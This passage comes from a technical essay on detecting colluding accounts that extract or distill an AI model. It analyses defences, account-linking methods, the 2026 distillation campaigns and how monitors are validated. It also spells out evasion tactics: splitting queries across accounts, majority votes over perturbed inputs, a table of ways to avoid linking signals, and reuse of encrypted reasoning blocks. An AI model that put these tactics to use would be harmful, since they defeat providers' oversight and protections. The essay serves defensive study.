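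In these experiments, fidelity stopped rising after 5,000 to 20,000 queries. This plateau is an experimental observation, although the paper concludes from it that the defence "imposes a theoretical upper bound on the extraction rate". The proofs show that the flipping rule satisfies the definition, which concerns two answers at a time, but they don't derive a maximum fidelity from it. Yan and colleagues object that the copies could still reach nearly 90% with many queries and that the work leaves open how to set the budget.

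BDPL stores its answers and shares them across accounts, so repeating an exact query from any account doesn't help a copier, but slightly altered inputs still get separate random flips. If the copier can assume that a small neighbourhood lies on one side of the boundary, a majority vote over about 540 slightly different inputs there would give the right label 95% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Those queries could all come from one account or be spread across 540 accounts.

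The counting bound covers the whole record. Let $H(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the service flipped a label. With two classes, a sensitive answer reveals at most $1-H(p)$ bits about the model on average, or 0.0036 bits for $p=53.5\%$. A group that received 5,000 sensitive answers would learn at most 18 bits from them on average, compared with 5,000 bits without the noise. Answers farther from the boundary can each reveal a full bit, so the provider has to count the two kinds separately.

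### Charging for answers in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but make suspicious users do more work to get them. Before receiving an answer, the user's computer must solve a puzzle by finding a string whose hash (a scrambled summary of fixed length) starts with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the provider can check the solution by computing one hash. The provider raises $k$ as its estimate of the user's privacy leakage grows.

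To estimate the leakage, the provider trains a committee of models on its own training data. If $n_i$ members vote for class $i$, $i^*$ is the winning class and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise assumed in the vote, the chance that noise changes the result is about

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which shrinks rapidly towards zero as the winner's lead grows. With 250 members and $\sigma=10$, the chance is practically zero for a vote of 200 to 50 and 24% for a vote of 130 to 120. Close votes have a higher privacy loss because a single training record could affect the result more.

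The provider adds up each user's costs and takes the difference $x$ from what an ordinary user would have accumulated after as many queries. The puzzle time grows as

$$f(x)=1.0075^{\,x}$$

These are the results for the digit model:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Privacy cost | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with digit images | 10,000 | 2,576 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.7% |
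| Copier with digit images who also uses unlabelled ones | 8,000 | 2,047 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.6% |
| Copier who alters a few digit images | 10,000 | 2,422 | 74 s | 91 s | 81.5% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 5,301 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 99.0% |
| Copier with invented images | 2 million | 1.39 million | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.7% |

The copier with unrelated photographs had to wait almost six hours instead of just over a minute, but the copier with digit images made the best copy and waited less than the ordinary user. One copy reached 99.6% fidelity at a privacy cost of 2,047, while another reached 81.5% at a cost of 2,422. The privacy cost is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model someone has learned, and it doesn't set an upper limit. The service also returns its answers without noise, so the costs aren't a differential-privacy guarantee for the training records.

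The required work rises exponentially with each user's total, so a group can reduce it by splitting the queries. The copier using unrelated photographs exceeded the ordinary user's total by 2,725. If 25 accounts shared the queries and the excess built up evenly, each account would exceed that total by only 109. The formula gives 2.3 for an excess of 109 and about 1,760 for an excess of 1,000, so the group would avoid nearly all of the extra work.

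Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the defence still works because each account has to solve its own puzzles, but splitting queries across accounts still reduces the total work. They also suggest setting the difficulty of each query's puzzle by that query's own leakage, regardless of who sends it. The total work would then be the same for one account as for 25, though 25 machines could finish it 25 times sooner. They left building and testing this version to future work. It would also do little against a copier whose queries look like an ordinary customer's.

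### How far the limits lie from the estimates

To compare an upper limit with a surrogate's score, the provider has to convert bits into fidelity. This is possible if nobody could have predicted the model's answers beforehand. Take again the model with 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no regions. If a record contains $B$ bits, the average fidelity $F$ of any copy (at or above 50%) must satisfy

$$1000\,\big(1-H(F)\big)\le B$$

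where $H(F)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose likelier answer has probability $F$. A record of 500 bits therefore allows at most 89%. A copier who visits 500 different regions and guesses the rest reaches 75%, so even here the limit is 14 points too high.

The gap is harder to close for real models. Judging by the surrogates in Duddu and colleagues' survey, 5,000 answers from their ten-category photograph classifier would probably produce a copy with 78% to 90% fidelity. The counting bound for 5,000 answers is 16,600 bits, which doesn't rule out 100% fidelity unless the provider knows how uncertain the copier was at the start.

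The gap can vanish for simple models, such as a logistic regression that returns exact probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews newer results for services that explain a decision by returning a similar input with a different outcome. Otto and colleagues (2026) proved how many such explanations are enough to recover a linear classifier. A provider could use that number to judge when a group may already have the whole model. But exact limits are hard to compute in general. *Efficient Active Auditing* proves that finding a small set of its bias-testing queries that can identify any candidate model is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

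For language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much information one response gives about a target property $T$, such as whether an attack has succeeded. If each response $B$ reveals $I(B;T)$ bits, the number of queries needed for an error rate of $\epsilon$ is at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}{I(B;T)}$$

At one bit per query, reaching an error rate of one in 1,024 takes at least ten queries, whether they come from one account or ten. *Spore* (2026) applies this formula to a private-data extraction attack and reports more than one bit per query on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its reference limit of 1.5 bits is based on observation, not proof. Both papers concern a particular secret, and the provider can't use the speed at which a group learns one secret to determine how much of the model's ability the group could copy.

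A provider can at least make the counting bound for text much tighter, because it knows the probability that its own model gave to each answer. It can compare this with the probability $q$ from any reference model that has not yet seen that answer. If $p$ is the original's probability for answer $t_i$ to query $x_i$, a standard inequality gives

$$I(M;T)\le\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\log_2\frac{p(t_i\mid x_i)}{q(t_i\mid x_i)}\right]$$

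The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over the models that the copier considered possible at the start, so a single record gives only an estimate. Suppose encoding the original model's answer takes 0.9 bits per token with the original and 1.1 with an open model. An answer of 1,000 tokens then adds about 200 bits to the limit instead of 16,600. The provider can train the reference model on each answer after scoring it, so that similar answers to a second account add less to the limit. The provider would still have to train a student model to find out how much those bits help on real tasks.

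## Deciding which accounts to count together

A group score, such as a coverage figure, a count of bits or a surrogate's fidelity, can be accurate only if the provider has picked the right accounts. The provider will underestimate what the group has learned if it leaves out members, and overestimate it if it includes accounts that never shared answers with the others, because the merged record then contains more than anyone has learned.

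Both errors can be large. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 equally likely regions, five accounts that send 300 random queries each and pool the answers cover 78% of the regions, but a provider that recognises only two of the five would report 45%. Five unrelated accounts that send the same number of queries cover only 26% each, but a provider that counts them together would report 78%. With a warning threshold of 50%, the first provider would miss the colluding group and the second would wrongly flag the unrelated accounts.

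The provider can't detect either mistake from the score. Adding an account normally raises a group's score or leaves it unchanged, so a provider that merged all its customers would find that they had learned nearly the whole model. The greedy search doesn't help either, since it doesn't depend on whether accounts have shared anything. The provider needs separate evidence of sharing, such as similarities between the accounts' queries, or records of network addresses and payments.

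### Linking accounts by how they query

*FDINet* (Hongwei Yao and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) describes the main published method for linking accounts by their queries. The method is designed for image classifiers. Copiers often send pictures that differ from the model's training pictures, and the model's internal response to them differs too. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same extraction attack differ from the training pictures in a similar way.

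The provider first chooses $K$ anchors for each class, which are the training images the model classifies most confidently. The team used 100 anchors per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for its other datasets. These anchors lie near the centre of each class, whereas Li and colleagues spread theirs across the whole feature space.

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and the output of a layer is called a feature map. When a query $x$ arrives and the model assigns it to class $c$, the system takes the feature maps from five layers and measures how far they are from those of each anchor in that class:

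$$I_j^l(x)=\left\lVert F^l(x)-F^l(x_{c,j})\right\rVert_2$$

Here $F^l(x)$ is the feature map of layer $l$, $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th anchor, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. With 100 anchors and five layers, each query gets a list of 500 distances, which the team calls its feature distortion vector. An ordinary picture of an aeroplane should be fairly close to the aeroplane anchors in every layer, while a picture of static that the model classifies as an aeroplane may be far from them.

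A small classifier then uses these vectors to judge whether each query resembles the training data, and the system averages its verdicts over a batch of queries from one account. Accounts that look harmless drop out at this stage. For each remaining pair of accounts, $u$ and $v$, the system compares the average distortion with a standard statistical test:

$$t=\frac{\bar I_u-\bar I_v}{s_p\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_u}+\dfrac{1}{n_v}}}$$

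The numerator is the difference between the two averages, $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of vectors, and $s_p$ is the standard deviation within the two accounts. The value of $t$ gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both accounts drew their queries from the same source. If the p-value is above 0.05, the system treats the accounts as colluding.

This test assumes that two accounts belong together unless their queries differ enough, so it makes mistakes when accounts send very few or very many queries. Two accounts with four queries each would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations before the test separated them, so it would link many unrelated accounts for lack of data. With 50,000 queries each, a difference of about 0.012 standard deviations is enough to separate them. Two accounts run by the same operator could easily differ by that much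 if one sent slightly more pictures of dogs. Even if colluding accounts drew their queries from the same source, the test would wrongly separate one pair in 20.

### How well the method works

Yao's team tested the system against six extraction attacks on four classifiers, which sorted everyday photographs, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. Two of the attacks altered a few of the original's training pictures, two picked pictures from a related public collection, and two trained a network to generate pictures. With batches of 50 queries, the system detected 80% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of ordinary batches. PRADA detected none of the attacks with batches of that size. With batches of 500, it detected nearly all the attacks that altered training pictures but at most 39% of the others.

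*FDINet* tested account linking on a simulated service with 100 accounts that each sent 50,000 queries. Between two and 20 of these accounts worked together on the same attack. The paper reports that its system identified colluding accounts with over 91% accuracy for every attack.

The 91% accuracy is the share of account pairs that the system judged correctly, and it is less impressive than it sounds because most pairs are not colluding. 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, of which only 190 are colluding even with 20 colluders. A monitor that never linked any accounts would be right about the other 4,760 pairs and score 96%. With two colluders, it would score 99.98%. The 9% of pairs that the system misjudged could include more than 400 false links.

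The accuracy formula uses the letter that elsewhere in the paper stands for the number of colluding accounts, so it is also possible that the team counted only pairs of colluders. In that case, 91% is the share of true links that the system found, and we don't know how often it linked unrelated accounts, which a provider would also need to know.

The system also had trouble telling apart the two attacks that used the same public picture collection, since their queries had similar distortion. The method detects a shared way of querying, so two unrelated copiers who download the same collection, or two students who follow the same tutorial, may look like one group. Conversely, if an operator had half its accounts send public pictures and the other half send invented ones, the system would probably classify them as two groups.

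Copiers who know about the system can partly evade it. The team simulated copiers who altered each picture so that its feature maps in a publicly available network resembled those of an anchor. For the CIFAR-10 model, this reduced the detection rate for one attack that used public pictures from 80% to as low as 32%, although attacks with invented pictures remained easy to detect. Other simulated copiers mixed in ordinary pictures until their batches passed as harmless, which took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. A reseller may not have to pay for these extra queries, because its other customers already send ordinary ones.

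Yao's team also compared its system with a monitor like the one Kesarwani and colleagues designed, which trains a proxy model on each account's queries. The monitor gave honest customers high scores, which the team counts as false alarms. But customers who send many realistic pictures may well have enough answers to build a good copy, even if they never intend to. The team's own score, which it also calls extraction status, is the average confidence that an account is attacking. A provider could use it to decide which accounts to examine, but not to estimate what those accounts have learned.

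All these tests used images. The team expects the method to transfer to language models but left that for future work.

### Millions of pairs

Even an accurate test produces mostly false links when colluding pairs are rare. A service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs:

$$\binom{10000}{2}=\frac{10000\times 9999}{2}=49{,}995{,}000$$

As an illustration, suppose a test wrongly links 9% of unrelated pairs. Among 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs, it would create about 4.5 million false links. If the only colluders were one group of 100 accounts, they would form 4,950 pairs. A test that found 91% of these would produce about 4,500 true links, or roughly one for every 1,000 false links.

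Each account would also have about 900 false links, so if the provider treated every chain of linked accounts as one group, almost every account would end up in the same group. If false links occur at random, large accidental groups start to form once the average account has more than one false link. With 10,000 accounts, that happens at a false-link rate of 0.01%.

Comparing fewer accounts greatly reduces the number of false links. Suppose the provider first filters out accounts that look harmless, and the filter keeps all 100 colluders but only 198 of the 9,900 honest accounts. The remaining 298 accounts form 44,253 pairs. The same test would then produce about 3,500 false links and 4,500 true ones, so more than half of the links would be correct. However, if each member of a colluding group looked like an ordinary customer, the filter would remove the group before the test could compare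 its accounts.

The provider can also combine several signals. If signal $i$ links a share $t_i$ of colluding pairs and a share $f_i$ of unrelated pairs, and the signals are independent, then for a pair that all of them link

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{colluding})}{\Pr(\text{unrelated})}=\frac{\text{colluding pairs}}{\text{unrelated pairs}}\times\frac{t_1}{f_1}\times\frac{t_2}{f_2}\times\cdots$$

In the example, the odds start at about 1 to 10,100. A signal with $t=91\%$ and $f=9\%$ multiplies them by about ten, so four such independent signals bring the odds to about even. But real signals are seldom independent. Colleagues may share a network address, a payment card and a set of prompts all because they work for the same company, and the three signals together may be little more evidence than any one of them.

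### Addresses, payments and timing

AI companies rely heavily on signals unrelated to what a model has revealed. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns in its February 2026 report using correlated network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), and indicators of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns.

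Prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but variations of it sent tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training material.

Honest customers can produce nearly all of these signals, and a careful operator can avoid them:

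| Signal | Honest accounts that may share it | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Colleagues in one office, students on one campus | Send requests through many proxies |
| Payment method | Accounts paid for by one employer | Use a different card for each account |
| Request metadata | Users of the same app | Remove or vary the metadata |
| Timing | A class with a deadline, scheduled company jobs | Add random delays |
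| Prompt pattern | Users of a popular template | Have a language model reword each prompt |

Direct evidence of sharing would be much stronger than any similarity between accounts. A campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026 shows where such evidence might come from. OpenAI encrypts its models' hidden reasoning and sends it as a block to the customer's software, which returns the block with each new request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the operators took blocks from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt them. Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that security researchers had found that such blocks also worked from other accounts and with other models of the same provider.

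If a provider recorded which account received each block, it could tell when a different account sent that block back. This would produce very few false links, since unrelated accounts would hardly ever hold the same block by chance. But it would link only accounts that exchange blocks, and accounts have less reason to do that now that OpenAI has closed the pathway that made another user's block readable.

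### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's February report attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of over 16 million. DeepSeek and Moonshot both sought reasoning skills, while Moonshot and MiniMax both sought programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

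In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the alleged activity the "largest known distillation attack" against its models.

Anthropic published another report in September. According to Tom's Hardware, it describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Users of Moonshot's Kimi model thought they were talking to Kimi but were getting answers from Claude, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot saved some of these conversations for training, as Xakep reports.

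On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about the July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and rose to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fit an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

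| Campaign | Source | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Anthropic | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Relayed Kimi requests over ten days, reported in September | Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Extraction of hidden reasoning, 24–25 July | OpenAI, according to The Tribune | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

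The apparent fall in the averages over the year is unreliable because the rows cover different lengths of time and count different things. The first row counts all exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the campaigns, while the last counts only requests that matched an extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. OpenAI said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware, so the 16,000 requests may not have produced 16,000 extracted traces.

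Individual accounts can also differ widely from the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, those accounts averaged between about 3,800 and 17,000 exchanges each, far above the overall average of 670. A limit on queries per account might have caught them, but it would not have stopped users who sent four extraction requests each. The detector by Yao's team, which can raise an alarm after 50 queries, would also have had too few queries to analyze if those users sent nothing else.

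The relayed Kimi requests came from ordinary people with all kinds of questions, so the queries of two accounts in the network need not have resembled each other. A test that looks for a shared way of querying would probably have missed the connection, while network and payment records might have revealed it. Counting these accounts together would still be right, at least for the conversations that Moonshot kept, because Moonshot held the answers from all of them.

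Groups also change over time. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others took their place within hours. The operator keeps the answers it has already collected, so a provider that starts from zero after every ban would underestimate what the operator knows. The provider has to keep the banned accounts' records in the group and link the replacements to them.

Later reports contain fewer figures for individual campaigns. In October, IBTimes UK relayed a claim by the news site The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. By then, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. In November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKDIARIO.

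### What the US agencies reported

The US government had made similar accusations before the autumn. In April, the White House alleged in a memo that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to evade detection, according to ASIS International. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

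According to the notice, one provider may see only part of a group because the accused companies send requests by several routes. They use the model developers' own services, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure details about the user. If a provider blocks one route, the companies switch to another. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among several developers, so an account need not correspond to one person.

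Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. A single company that runs automated jobs overnight could trigger the first two. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records to find campaigns spread across several services.

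Some details in the notice are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5 among these models, but OpenAI released it only in August 2025, months after R1. Perhaps the agencies gave approximate dates or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The notice's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI has published, so nobody needs a false account to learn from it.

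### Who was behind the accounts?

To compute a group's score, the provider needs to know that the accounts pool their answers, but not which person or company is behind them. Knowing who is behind them can still improve the estimate, because the provider may then learn which models the copier already has, and so what starting point to assume for a surrogate or student.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its February attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's product plans. OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI didn't say how many of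 the users were linked to Moonshot.

This uncertainty affects the score. OpenAI found the wider cluster of 15,000 users by the related patterns in their prompts, but unrelated people can learn the same trick. The security researchers who reported the weakness ran their own tests in early July, about when OpenAI says the campaign began. Their requests might well have matched a search for the pattern, even though they were trying to help OpenAI fix the problem.

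The companies collected all these figures themselves, and outsiders can't check them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. IBTimes UK adds that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged campaigns. The companies making the accusations are also competitors of the ones they accuse. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a further reason for them.

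In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon that month to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. The US agencies later claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot's denial covers only how it built Kimi K3, so it could be true even if people at the company collected answers from American models for other purposes.

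Others object to how the US companies describe the practice. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai refers to "so-called 'adversarial distillation'" and complains that American laboratories accuse China of theft and of endangering national security for using a widely accepted technique. Such accusations are not limited to Chinese companies. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Whether a developer was allowed to use the answers is a legal question that does not affect how much the developer learned from them.

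### Honest groups

A company that buys 50 accounts for its staff may look exactly like a group of copiers. The accounts use the same network and payment card, and the staff may send prompts from the same template. If the company stores everyone's answers in one database, the provider is right to count the accounts together. A high score then means the company could build a good copy of the model, but it doesn't show that the company intends to.

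If 200 students in a university class send the same homework problem, their queries resemble each other even more than the company's do, but each student normally keeps only their own answers. Pooling the students would therefore overstate what anyone knows. The overstatement may be small in a score that accounts for overlap, because the students all ask much the same thing.

Resellers fall in between. One reseller may pass answers on and delete them, while another may keep them all, and their traffic can look identical to the provider. The provider could ask resellers to disclose what they store, or require disclosure by contract, but would have difficulty checking. Until it knows what a reseller keeps, it could calculate one score for each customer, if the reseller identifies them, and another for all the reseller's traffic together.

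The same approach works whenever membership is uncertain. The provider can report a range instead of deciding whether each account is in or out. In the example with 1,000 regions, suppose the provider is sure that two accounts share answers and thinks each of three others has an independent 50% chance of belonging to the group. The two certain members cover 45% of the regions, and all five cover 78%. The expected coverage, averaged over the possible groups, is 64%.

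For a case like the July campaign, OpenAI could compute one score for the core cluster and another for all 15,000 users. If even the higher score were low, it wouldn't matter much which users belonged together. If the core cluster alone had learned a great deal, OpenAI could act against it without first deciding whether the other users belonged with it. That decision would matter most when the two scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

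### The privacy cost of linking users

Searching for groups of colluding accounts means collecting and comparing information about everyone, including the great majority who never try to copy a model. People often have good reasons to keep accounts apart. An employee may use one account for work and another for questions about their health, and a journalist may use a separate account to protect a source. A system that links accounts by network address, payment method and writing style could connect these accounts and reveal the connections to anyone who gained access to its results.

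If request metadata was enough for Anthropic to identify individual researchers who were using fraudulent accounts, similar records might identify ordinary customers who make no effort to hide. Sharing such records between companies, as the US agencies recommend, would reveal more campaigns but also let more organisations connect a person's activity across services.

A provider can reduce this loss of privacy by linking only accounts that a filter has already flagged, which also reduces the number of false links. It could also replace network addresses with scrambled codes that still show whether two addresses match. An ordinary hash isn't enough to hide the addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can try them all. The provider would need to include a secret key in the calculation and change it regularly. Each change would protect past activity from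 later comparison, but it would also make it harder to link a replacement account to one banned months earlier.

A contract may also forbid the provider to keep a customer's prompts. The provider could then store a compact summary instead, such as the list of anchors that an account has covered, which is enough to compute a group's coverage. However, the list would still show roughly which subjects the customer had asked about, and the provider could no longer check a high score by training a surrogate, which requires the actual queries and answers.

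## Testing whether the measurement can be trusted

A provider can test the monitor on groups it sets up itself, because it knows their members and can check each group's score against the copy the group built. It can't do this for real groups, because it never sees their copies. It also needs to know how high the score goes when nobody is colluding, which it can learn only from ordinary customers.

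### Simulated groups

To simulate an attack, the provider creates accounts that query an original model and decides which of them share their answers. At several points during the attack, it computes the group's score from the pooled record, trains a surrogate on the same record, and measures the surrogate's fidelity on realistic inputs. Kesarwani and colleagues compared score and fidelity for single accounts but not for groups. If the score is itself the fidelity of a surrogate, the provider must train the surrogate used in the check with a different method, preferably a better one, or the check will just reproduce the score.

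Checking that a score rises as a group keeps querying is a weak test, because fidelity usually rises with the number of queries and a simple query count would pass it too. A more informative test compares groups that sent the same number of queries but chose them differently. Juuti and colleagues tried four attacks on a traffic-sign classifier with about 110,000 queries each, and the copies agreed with the original on 0.2%, 16.9%, 47.6% and 62.5% of test images.

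A good monitor would rank these four attacks in the same order. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, compares the groups pair by pair. If the score and the fidelity put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ groups

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The four attacks form six pairs, so a score that swapped only the best two would get $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. A query count would tie all four and get zero.

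*FDINet* contains a partial test of this kind. Its team tested a version of Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor, which gave very low scores to two attacks that used generated pictures. For CIFAR-10, one attack produced a copy whose three best guesses included the right category 35% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing. The other attack's copy reached 97%. If both copies came from the queries that the monitor scored, the second low score was badly wrong. However, the monitor scored only 50,000 queries, and attacks with generated pictures have used as many as 20 million, so the good copy may have come from many more queries than the monitor scored. The comparison means little unless the score and the fidelity come from the same queries.

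The choice of surrogate also affects the result. Juuti and colleagues built digit classifiers of five designs, with one to five layers, and copied each using surrogates of every design. Surrogates simpler than the original agreed with it much less, and some got worse as the attack went on. A provider that validated its monitor with too simple a surrogate would measure low fidelity and wrongly conclude that the monitor's scores were too high.

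The provider can run one check without a surrogate by dividing the same queries and answers among one, ten or 100 accounts and computing the group's score each time. The score should stay the same because the group always ends up with the same answers. Coverage computed from merged boxes passes this check, but a sum of the accounts' separate scores doesn't. *FlowGuard* uses a similar design to test detectors, sending an attack through one client and then spreading the same number of queries across 100 clients.

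The provider has to repeat these tests for each type of model. A score of 50% might correspond to a fidelity of 70% for a decision tree and 95% for an image classifier. The score could still rank groups correctly within each model, but the two models would need different warning thresholds.

### Strangers who score like colluders

Even a score that follows fidelity perfectly can't show whether anyone has pooled answers. In the example with 1,000 regions, five strangers who each send 300 random queries together reach the same 78% as five colluders. If the colluders also choose their queries at random and exchange the answers outside the service, no analysis of the queries and answers can tell the two groups apart, because their records have the same statistical properties.

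Searching for the best-informed group makes the problem worse, because the search picks out strangers whose queries happen to complement each other. Coverage varies little between random groups of five, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. But by a rough calculation, a greedy search would find a group with about 84% coverage among 1,000 such customers, and about 86% among 100,000. A fixed threshold therefore produces more false alarms as the service gains customers.

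The effect is much larger when customers specialise. Suppose the regions fall into ten subjects of 100 each, and every customer sends 300 random queries about one subject, enough to cover 95% of it. If ten customers are picked at random, some will have the same subject, so together they will cover about 63% of the model on average. A search would pick one customer for each subject and report 95%, although none of them has explored more than a tenth of the model.

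Juuti and colleagues had a similar worry about single accounts. They pointed out that nobody had evaluated the false-alarm rate of the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues, and that the rate might be high because an honest customer can explore large parts of the input space.

### A baseline from honest customers

The provider can find out what is normal by scoring random groups of its own customers. For a suspected group of five accounts, it draws five others that sent about as many queries in the same period, computes their joint score, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $m$ random groups score at least as high as the suspected one, the probability of such a high score by chance is about

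$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

With 999 random groups, of which four score as high, $p$ is 0.005.

The groups being compared must have the same number of queries because heavier use alone raises the score. Five strangers with 600 random queries each would cover 95% of the regions. The provider may also have to match the groups by subject matter, since the accounts of five hospitals could look unusual compared with random customers but normal compared with other hospitals. Undetected colluders have little effect on this baseline. If 100 of 10,000 accounts collude, only about one in 1,000 random groups of five contains two or more of them.

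An unusually high or low score suggests that the accounts coordinated their queries. Three accounts that divide the regions among themselves cover 90%, compared with 59% for three strangers. Accounts that all run the same attack may cover less than strangers do, but so may the accounts of students working on the same homework.

The comparison fails if the provider found the group by searching for the highest score. The 84% group among 1,000 honest customers lies six standard deviations above the average random group, so the test would report collusion with near certainty even though nobody had colluded. A fair test compares the group with the highest-scoring group that the same search finds in earlier periods without a campaign.

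Khilar also sets the detector's threshold using only traffic from earlier weeks, allowing an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign. Khilar separately reports an "oracle" version, which takes its threshold from the same campaign-free weeks used in the test. This version shows how well a measure ranks campaigns, but a provider couldn't use it in practice. Khilar analyses each week with and without the simulated campaign, and counts a detection only if the alarm goes off with the campaign and not without it.

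A 1% limit on the weekly false-alarm rate is hard to verify. If the weeks are independent, a provider with a year of campaign-free weeks and no false alarms can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5.6%. Lowering that bound to under 1% would take 299 campaign-free weeks without a false alarm, or almost six years.

The honest traffic also has to be realistic. To test PRADA, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients by drawing 6,000 images at random for each. They then added a more lifelike case, a car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. With the alarm threshold at 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms for any honest client but missed one of the four attacks on the traffic-sign classifier. At the more sensitive setting of 0.94, it caught that attack after 440 queries and, apart from the car, wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest batches. But it raised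 many false alarms for the car, a problem that a test using only randomly drawn images would have missed.

### No common benchmark

There appears to be no public benchmark for colluding extraction. Researchers have built their own simulations, which differ in size and measure different things:

| Work | Accounts in the test | Colluders | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesarwani and colleagues | 10, all attackers | Groups of 1, 3 and 5 | How much of the model the best-informed group has learned |
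| *FDINet* | 100 | 2 to 20 | Whether the system links accounts correctly |
| *FlowGuard* | 100 identities for one attack | All 100 | Whether detectors still notice the attack |
| Khilar | 101 to 364 in weeks with a campaign | 50 | Whether the alarm goes off in the right weeks |

Only the test by Kesarwani and colleagues estimates what a group has learned, and it includes no honest accounts. In Khilar's tests, colluders make up 14% to 50% of the accounts. A method that detects colluders at those proportions may well miss 50 among 100,000 accounts, or 0.05%.

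A useful benchmark would need realistic honest traffic, colluding groups with known members, and copies of the model trained on those groups' pooled records. The honest traffic is probably the hardest part to publish, because it consists of customers' private questions.

### Answers missing from the record

A group may know much more than its pooled record shows, because it can also query the same model through a cloud platform whose logs the provider doesn't see. If the group sent 900 random queries directly and another 900 through such a platform, the provider would calculate a coverage of 59% when the true figure was 83%. The error would be the same if the other 900 came from accounts the provider had failed to link to the group.

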